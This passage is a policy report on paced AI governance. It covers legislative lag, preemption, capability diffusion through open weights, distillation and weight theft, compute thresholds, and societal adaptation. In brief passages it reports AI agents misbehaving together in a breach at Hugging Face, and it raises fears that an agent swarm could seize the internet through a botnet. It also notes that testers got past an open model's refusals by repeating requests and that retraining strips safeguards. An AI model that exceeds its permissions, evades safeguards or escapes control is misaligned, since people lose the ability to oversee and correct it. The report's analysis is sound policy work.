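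The EU could pass its law without every member state agreeing, but still took more than four years. ChatGPT appeared halfway through, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. The IAEA was quicker, perhaps partly because it offered countries help with civilian nuclear power as well as inspections.

The cyber norms are the least encouraging case. According to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column by a defence and technology adviser, the UN expert group deadlocked in 2017. The UN then ran two rival processes, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States. In 2021 both reaffirmed the same 11 norms, which are still not binding. The column concludes that the main adversaries have to take part, and that a decade-long process cannot keep up with AI. It also argues that the norms were worth having because they gave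 governments a common language and a habit of consulting each other.

If governments proposed an AI agency in January 2027 and it took as long to set up as the IAEA did, it would begin work in August 2030. Negotiations on stage three therefore have to start well before anyone needs the agency, and probably before anyone knows exactly what it should inspect.

### Buying time

The growth depends only on the ratio of *L* to *d*, so slowing AI down would have the same effect on this calculation as speeding Congress up. If capability doubled every seven months instead of every four, a law that took 24 months would be as far behind as one that took just under 14 months on the faster trend.

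This is one way to read Amodei's September essay. He had thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive or manipulate people to any significant degree, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

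He changed his mind about the pace because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because a group of agents had behaved badly together in the Hugging Face breach. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He sells the technology and has privileged knowledge of it, and outsiders have few ways to check his forecast.

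The essay proposes three steps, which do not have to happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab gives outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own rules. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
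- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

These resemble the three stages, but Amodei does not expect legislation to pass soon enough to come first. His forecast ends in September 2027, while a bill introduced in January 2027 would not pass until January 2029 if it took 24 months. He therefore wants companies to set standards together while legislators work, as he explains in a passage quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

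The plan depends on the labs using the time well and on outsiders being able to see that they do. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the embedded evaluators but says the labs have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also notes that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely but doesn't explain how the company would find out. Even if the plan works, a year or two is about enough time to pass a national law, while every international arrangement in the table took at least three and a half years.

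### The gap between state and federal law

The order in which parts of a law take effect can matter as much as the date it passes. OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 would have Congress adopt the main duties in existing state laws, require testing before release, and override state rules on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that these parts would not be ready together. Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but the federal tests, the definitions of key terms and the supply of qualified assessors would take years to build. Companies would therefore be free of the state laws before the federal system could replace them.

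The Institute for Security and Technology considers disclosure the part closest to ready, because the labs' published frameworks and California's SB 53 already provide templates. Testing is further off because there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is improving itself. OpenAI's plan would let a company release its model if the government's testers missed their deadline, so the testing requirement would have little force if testing started slowly.

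The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan carried a similar risk. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft's six-monthly audits of large developers would have expired after three years, along with its freeze on state laws. If the government had needed two years to license competent auditors, the audits would have operated for only one. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Under the growth formula, task length would increase 512-fold in three years at the faster rate and about 35-fold at the slower one.

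In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had warned the month before that a ban without a federal plan would be "the worst of both worlds", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*.

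The industry argues for overriding state laws on the grounds that different rules in 50 states are expensive to follow, especially for small companies. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the panel that a consistent national approach is what matters. Consistency is a reasonable aim for ordinary consumer rules, but small companies have less at stake in laws on frontier models, which mostly exempt them.

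Congress can avoid the gap in two ways. It can leave stricter state laws in force, as Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would. Amodei also favours this in his November essay, which thezvi quotes. Or Congress can cancel state laws only after an independent body confirms that the federal system works. That would give companies that want a single rulebook a reason to help build the system quickly.

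### Evidence for an earlier or later start

Incident reporting, published frameworks and outside testing can start before anyone agrees on a pass mark for models. It is harder to decide when a regulator should be able to block a model because of its test results.

Better tests would justify moving up the date when a regulator can block a model's release. If separate teams testing the same model reached the same conclusion, and their results predicted what users later managed to do with it, a legislature could reasonably make release depend on such tests. If the teams kept disagreeing, the legislature would do better to keep testing compulsory and limit blocking to emergencies. Strict rules on biological risk could wait, at least until the next model, if novices using the best model in laboratory trials did no better at the hardest steps than novices without it.

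A second serious breach, at a lab that had tightened its controls after July, would be a reason to act before the tests are good. It would show that the labs cannot yet contain their own systems, which matters regardless of benchmark results. Reports from embedded evaluators that a lab was ignoring its own rules would also be a reason to act early. If the evaluators had full access for a year and found the rules working, Congress could take longer over the details.

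The long lead times for stage three are a reason to start talks now. How soon binding rules have to follow depends mostly on how many developers can build dangerous models and how far those developers are behind the leading labs.

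## How fast capable models spread

In 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones. National laws usually take longer than that to pass, and international agreements take several times longer. The estimate of this gap comes from benchmark scores of released models, so it leaves out theft, which could put a model in other hands before its release. It also may not hold for the most dangerous abilities.

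### Four routes

| Route | What the recipient needs | When it can start | Who gets the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Hardware to run it | When the developer publishes the weights | Anyone |
| Independent development | Compute, data and skilled researchers | At any time, and more cheaply each year | Another developer |
| Distillation | A model of its own, and the leading model's answers | When outsiders can query the leading model | Another developer |
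| Theft | A way into the lab | As soon as the weights exist | The thief, and anyone the thief passes it to |

The routes can combine. A company can distil a rival's model to improve its own and then publish the weights, so an ability that the rival sold under supervision becomes available to everyone.

People still need hardware to run an openly released model. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with frontier performance within a year. Governments therefore have a short time before criminals can use a given ability on rented servers, and somewhat longer before people can use it on a home computer.

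Independent development gets cheaper as algorithms improve. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a roughly threefold fall each year. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, according to RAND (2024), a US research organisation. If compute needs kept falling threefold a year, three years of better algorithms would cut that to under $3 million, even if chips got no cheaper, though this excludes salaries and failed experiments.

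### Distillation

Distillation is a normal technique. Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics distil commercial models for research, as Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee. The dispute is over competitors who distil models without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might look like ordinary use. (Computer Weekly adds that people have widely accused the American labs of training on other people's data without permission.)

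In an advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against the three Chinese companies that Anthropic had named and three others, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. When the White House made a similar charge in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

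Even if the accusations are true, distillation cannot explain everything these companies have achieved. Billions of tokens are few next to the trillions used to train a large model from scratch, so the distiller still needs a capable model to start from. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a careful claim by Michael Kratsios of the White House that distillation lets foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. The copies may do well on common tasks but worse on rare or difficult ones.

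A lab can delay distillation by limiting who may query its model. When Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, it also made the model harder to distil.

### Theft of weights

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, is the usual framework for judging how well labs protect their weights from theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including staff from labs and national security agencies, and listed 38 methods of attack, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins.

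RAND sorts attackers into five groups by their resources, and the experts estimated how likely each group was to succeed with each method. Five matching security levels describe what a lab would need to keep each group out. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, level 1 stops amateurs and level 3 stops more advanced criminals or insiders. Level 5 is for a lab that a state has made a priority target. Protection rises unevenly between levels. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond the three weakest groups but feasible for states with large hacking operations, so a lab at level 3 may have no defence against them.

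On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the two companies' security, told the *Financial Times* that neither was fully at level 3. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Rosen said a higher level would mean isolating systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can access, which could slow development.

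Anthropic similarly acknowledged in an August risk report that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The company added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level of security.

It is much less clear whether a state has already stolen a frontier model. RAND counted one certain leak of a leading model, Meta's LLaMA, and one arguable case, from the French company Mistral. In 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI said it had learned of an attack on a top American company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report*. The stolen property could have been weights, code or something else. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence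 that no state has stolen a model, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

The large size of a model's weights helps defenders because it slows theft. If a lab limits outgoing traffic from its secure servers to one megabit a second, copying a one-terabyte model takes about 93 days. Algorithmic ideas are much harder to protect because an employee can give one away in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the theft of such ideas could save a rival years of work. The thief would still need compute to use the ideas, but less than without them.

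### What falling costs do to a compute threshold

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *k* each year, a model that once took *C* FLOP can be matched after *t* years with

$$\frac{C}{k^t}$$

The table applies this to a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, the threshold in California's SB 53. It uses the threefold rate, and a sixfold rate to test a faster case.

| Years later | Compute for the same ability, 3-fold fall a year | Compute for the same ability, 6-fold fall a year |
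|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After one year, a developer can match the original model with a third of the compute or less, which is well below California's threshold. Matching it with less compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 becomes possible after 2.1 years at the slower rate and 1.3 years at the faster one.

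Data from Epoch AI give a rough check on these rates. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scores 126. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth as much, and scores 133. This implies that the compute needed to reach a given score fell at least 2.8-fold a year.

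The result is very different for a more recent pair, GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scores 150. Kimi K2.5 appeared less than six months later, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 148, a difference within the margin of error. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, an 11-fold reduction would take 2.2 years. Moonshot may have found unusually good algorithms, distilled American models or tuned its model to the benchmarks. Epoch also labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, so the real reduction may be smaller.

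Kimi K2.5 falls below every compute-based legal threshold described so far in this report. xAI's Grok 4 took perhaps 86 times as much compute (another speculative estimate) and scores slightly lower. A rule based only on compute would cover Grok 4 but not the Chinese model, which anyone can download. The EU's AI Office can designate models that fall below its threshold, so EU law could still cover such a model.

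Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold over time, but this would extend the rule to many more developers, including some whose models pose little danger. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, the threshold would have to fall from 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^24 operations in three years to keep covering that ability.

A fixed threshold is still useful, because the developers with the most compute will usually be the first to discover a new ability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better efficiency. The "access effect" lets more developers reach a given level of performance, while the "performance effect" lets each developer get more from the compute it already has. Suppose a leader has 10^27 FLOP, a follower has 10^25, and algorithms become three times more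 efficient. The follower can now build a model that used to take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, while the leader can build one that would have taken 3 × 10^27, which nobody has done before.

This argument assumes that both developers can use the better algorithms and that extra compute keeps improving their models. If returns to compute diminish sharply, followers can catch up. Otherwise, the leader usually encounters a new danger first and has some time to warn others. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP will then cover the model in which the danger first appears but miss later models that match its capabilities with less compute. The threshold is therefore good enough for stage one and the start of stage two, but not for stage three.

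### The measured lag

Epoch's main estimate, from May 2026, is that open models trail closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

This test favors open models. Epoch resampled its benchmark data and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples, so uncertain scores make the lag look shorter. When Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

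The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. One test gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months before it, and V4-Pro was five months behind.

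The other test was a set of simulated networks that a model had to attack on its own. Attacking the network AISI describes in detail involves 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking at the time. So the headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

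Other estimates are similar. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated a lag of four to eight months, based on outside data. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Most recently, on 16 October, Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking.

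| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability since January 2023 | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | General ability, from outside data | 4–8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
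| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

These figures do not show a clear trend. The lag AISI measured narrowed from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, while Epoch's general lag widened slightly. The October figure is longer than most of AISI's July results, but it comes from a different set of tests.

The methods also measure the lag differently. AISI and yaroslavvb compare release dates, while Epoch averages the lag over every day, including the days before the next open model comes out. If an open model is four months behind at release and its successor arrives three months later, the lag grows from four months to seven over that period and averages 5.5 months.

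### What an average can hide

A model can score well on average and still be weak in the ability that matters. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 vulnerabilities in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and could not manage the hardest levels. CAISI had earlier judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

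Distillation may be part of the reason. If an American lab's public model refuses to write exploits, a company that trains its own model on the public model's answers will get few examples of them.

Small differences in skill can also make a large difference in whether a model completes a task with many steps. Suppose an attack has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes the attack about 60% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes it only about 11% of the time. The two models would score fairly close together on a test of single steps. A modest improvement to an open model could therefore suddenly make it dangerous.

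Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. Epoch says open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. The forum post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that tests may underrate open models, since testers often run them through outside companies whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

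A full attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with the open model V4-Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 71 attempts would be 76%. But more attempts will not help if the model cannot do one of the steps.

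The averages also describe past lags, which have varied. Open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. DeepSeek took only four months to produce a capable open alternative to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, though it did not fully catch up. AISI warns that its July result does not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI has seen. It also cautions against applying its results to other abilities. A four-month lag on a general index is therefore poor evidence about when an open model could help someone make a biological weapon.

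### Marginal risk

A short lag is a problem only if the open model lets people do harm that they could not easily do already. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) call this the marginal risk, meaning the risk of deliberate misuse that an open model adds beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. They found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several kinds of misuse, and thought the risk was low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. They expected this to change as models and society's defences improved.

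*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step assessment of the risk that an open model adds. An analyst specifies the threat, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties.

When developers fix a flaw in the Firefox browser, the fix can become public before users receive the update. Epoch reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

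- **Threat:** Criminals attack Firefox users before the update reaches them.
- **Existing risk:** Skilled people can already work backwards from a fix to the flaw, but there are few of them and they need time.
- **Existing defences:** Users are safe once they install the update.
- **What the model adds:** A cheap supply of exploits for people without those skills. To measure it, Epoch would also need results from people working without the model and from closed models with their safeguards on.
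- **Difficulty of defence:** Moderate for Firefox, whose developers could send out fixes faster or publish them later. It would be much harder for hospital equipment that rarely gets updates.
- **Uncertainty:** Attackers may find other obstacles outside a test, such as security software that detects them.

On this evidence, the marginal risk for hacking is probably higher than it was in 2024, though nobody has measured it well. Closed models are not a full substitute for open ones to an attacker, because their safeguards stop some misuse and their developers can ban accounts. Open models have little comparable protection. AISI got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times, and Kimi K3 helped with exploits without refusing.

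Defenders also benefit from the spread of capable models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the breach by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points are reasonable. Hugging Face had skilled engineers who could use the model during an attack, but many potential victims have no such engineers.

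The evidence on biology is thinner. AISI reports that leading models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions and laboratory troubleshooting, but this does not show how much an open model would add to what an attacker could already get from textbooks and closed models.

The choice of baseline can also make every release look harmless, if analysts compare each new open model only with those already available. Ten releases that each add one percentage point to an attacker's chance of success add ten points in all, but an analyst who looked only at the latest would report one. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available at the start of 2024, would avoid this. Current models are still the right comparison for a developer deciding whether to publish today, because holding back a model does little good when an equally capable one is already free to download.

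### How to measure the window

A better measurement would track particular dangerous abilities instead of average scores. Testers could choose a task, such as attacking a realistic network from start to finish, keep the details secret, and record when the first closed model could do it reliably and when an open model could do it for a price that a criminal would pay. They should remove the open model's safeguards and work as hard to get good results from it as an attacker would. AISI did not do this in July, and thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly as a result.

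The time a capability takes to spread should be measured from when a lab's internal model gains it, because that is when theft becomes worthwhile and defenders could start to prepare. Most published estimates start from the public release, which may be months later. Evaluators embedded in the lab could provide the earlier date. Security audits would have to cover theft separately, since a stolen model may never appear on a public benchmark.

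Repeating this for several abilities would show whether four to seven months is typical or whether some dangerous skills spread much faster than others. Governments that plan around the window need the shortest plausible figure as well as the average. Mythos Preview would be a good first test, because the date when an open model first matches it on AISI's tests would be better evidence about the window than another general index.

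## What a regulator can do once capable models are widely held

When someone publishes an open model that matches Mythos Preview, governments will lose the means they used to control the original. In June 2026, one letter from the US government made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a while, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls such steps a de facto licensing regime. They worked because each company controlled every copy of its model, but nobody can contact everyone who has downloaded an open model.

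A regulator also has no single developer to inspect, because the person who does harm with an open model may have changed it, and the company that first trained it may be abroad. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that a small team with the weights can remove safeguards cheaply, and that some developers never include them.

A regulator is unlikely to notice someone retraining a widely held model. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, so retraining a 100-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP. A rented cluster of 32 H100 chips could do that in about four hours. The EU AI Act's strictest duties for model developers begin at 10^25 FLOP, more than 50,000 times as much.

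Compliance has to be much closer to perfect when many people hold a model. If five labs each have a 1% chance of allowing a catastrophic misuse in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%. With 5,000 holders at 1% each, it is practically certain that at least one will. To get back to 4.9%, each holder's chance would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

### Where a regulator can still act

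| Who | Duty | What the regulator needs to know | How people evade it | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer, before release | Test the model as an attacker would use it, and withhold the weights if it fails | Test results, and access to repeat the tests | Release from a country without the rule | Delays; some useful models stay closed |
| Model hosts | Take down specified models; identify uploaders | Which files are copies of a banned model | Alter the file, or share it directly | Researchers lose copies they rely on |
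| Cloud providers | Identify customers; report large or suspicious jobs | Who is paying, and roughly what they run | False identities, foreign providers, many small jobs | Less privacy; paperwork for every customer |
| Chip owners | Declare or license large clusters | Where the chips are and who controls them | Smuggling; clusters below the limit | Paperwork for companies and universities |
| Suppliers of dangerous materials | Screen orders and customers | What a customer ordered, and why | Split orders; suppliers that don't screen | Slower deliveries to laboratories |
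| Users | Obey laws against harmful use; register some AI agents | Who did what, with which system | Anonymity; operating from abroad | Surveillance and compliance costs |

A strict duty does the most good when it applies before publication, because the decision to publish is the developer's last one that affects every copy. The duty should include testing retrained versions of the model, since an attacker can retrain it. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It reported that the retrained model still fell short of o3, a closed model it already sold.

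The test could be secret, as Hassabis proposes. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the June executive order tells US security agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Developers can choose whether to ask for an assessment. A developer of an open model should have to pass by a wider margin than a developer of a closed one, since it cannot correct a mistake after release and other people may find ways to improve the model.

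Sites that host model files can mostly just slow down casual users. People can share the files elsewhere, as they did with Meta's leaked LLaMA, and changing a single weight is enough to defeat a filter that looks for identical files. Cloud providers can do more, because an attacker who wants to run thousands of copies of a model probably has to rent chips from someone. Providers could cut off a customer whose machines are attacking other networks, even if they don't know which model the customer is using.

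In biology, suppliers of dangerous materials are in the best position to prevent misuse. A company that makes DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen, whatever model the customer consulted. This protection does not weaken as models spread, provided nearly all suppliers take part. There is no equivalent check for hacking, because an attacker needs little beyond a computer and an internet connection.

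Rules for users apply even to people who run their own copies of a model. Bernardi and colleagues count the threat of punishment as one way to prevent harmful use, but punishment will not deter a terrorist who expects to die, or hackers whose own government protects them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules on use are also often more onerous than rules on models, partly because compliance costs discourage businesses from adopting AI.

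A rule that depends on knowing who the users are can end up cutting off everyone. In June, Anthropic shut out all users because it could not tell which were foreign nationals, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. A narrower option is to register AI agents, one of the legal structures that *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) examines. A bank could then refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, whichever model it ran on. Criminals would presumably try to steal registered identities.

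### Licensing hardware, training and release

The broadest scheme combines several of these points of control. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a US regime with three parts:

- **Hardware.** The government would track and license the hardware for making frontier models.
- **Creation.** It would track and license the training of those models.
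- **Dissemination.** Anyone who wanted to distribute a frontier model would need a licence.

Licences for hardware, model creation and dissemination all work best before a model spreads. Hardware licences would still be useful afterwards, because the next generation of models will need large clusters. Creation licences would cover new training runs but not the models people already have. Dissemination licences would matter most before the first release, since refusing one after a million downloads would change little.

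LawAI expects that a full regime would need substantial new legislation. Existing export rules, for example, generally do not cover software published without restrictions, so the power that the US government used against Anthropic's closed models would probably not have stopped a developer from publishing its weights. A new law might also fail in court. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) lists free speech and due process among the possible constitutional grounds for challenging limits on releasing models.

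### Safeguards that survive retraining

Developers can try to make the weights harder to misuse. Most safeguards teach a finished model to refuse harmful requests, and retraining can undo that. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues thought "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, would be harder to reverse. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) reports that protections added after the main training have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining.

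In one study, researchers filtered text about biological threats out of the training data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens about biological threats, and the filtering did not make them noticeably worse at unrelated tasks.

This is a large improvement, but the attack would take a single H100 only about nine hours, by the same rule of six operations per parameter per token. The result is good evidence of protection against amateurs, but much weaker evidence of protection against a well-funded group. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, for instance from a web search.

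Filtering is less promising for hacking. Writing and correcting software well takes much of the same knowledge as finding flaws in it, so a developer could not easily remove one skill and keep the other. Filtering also has to begin before training, and it gives no protection against developers who choose not to do it. A government could require it for open models with extensive knowledge of biology, as long as vaccine researchers could get the unfiltered version some other way.

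### Denying access or preparing for it

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's founder Alexandr Wang argued for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other hostile actors, much as governments keep uranium from them. They proposed tracking advanced chips, protecting the weights of dangerous models from theft and leaks, and building safeguards into publicly available models. They argued that attackers have the advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure, where a cure or a repair can take far longer than an attack.

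Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts most of what advocates of nonproliferation say about the danger, but thinks trying to deny people access to the technology will fail. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes policies that target the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at the time, from those that target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The frontier gets more expensive to reach, so few developers are there, but a fixed capability, which is what terrorists need, gets cheaper to reach each year.

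Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would become more intrusive and less effective in the same way. Even without this problem, nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out. They were enforceable partly because weapons need enriched uranium.

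Toner would use the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread as an "adaptation buffer" in which society prepares. Governments could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and help hospitals and power companies improve their computer security. They could also lengthen the buffer by delaying open release or predicting dangerous capabilities sooner.

The two sides are closer than Toner's title suggests. She supports limited delays, and Hendrycks and his co-authors concede that denial is not a permanent solution and say it gives governments time to strengthen society's defences. They disagree mainly about how long denial can last and how much intrusion it justifies. Toner is more persuasive about the long run, because the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen quickly. But a six-month buffer is too short if a defence takes five years to build.

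Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if several threats arrived within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

Bernardi and colleagues give a method for working out what adaptation requires. They follow the path from a model's development and spread to its use, the first harm and the wider impact. Controls on models act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the others. They divide it into three parts, which for an attack on a hospital's computers might look like this:

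- **Avoidance** makes the attempt less likely, for example through agreements between countries to prosecute hackers.
- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by fixing flaws first.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after a successful attack, for example with backup power and plans for restoring the systems.

The benefits of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply, so three partly effective measures can together prevent most of the harm. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year, 10% of them succeed, and each success costs $10 million, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the success rate, and remedy halves the cost of each success, the expected loss falls to $12.5 million a year.

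Someone still has to pay for the measures and make people use them. Society took decades to act against smoking after its harm was widely understood, as Bernardi and colleagues point out, but it may have only months to respond to AI.

### Early access for defenders

The clearest test of adaptation so far is Project Glasswing. From April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a model as good. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

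Finding flaws proved easy. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after about a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Security researchers checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated high or critical, and confirmed that about 91% were real and 62% were that serious. If the 62% rate holds for the rest, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

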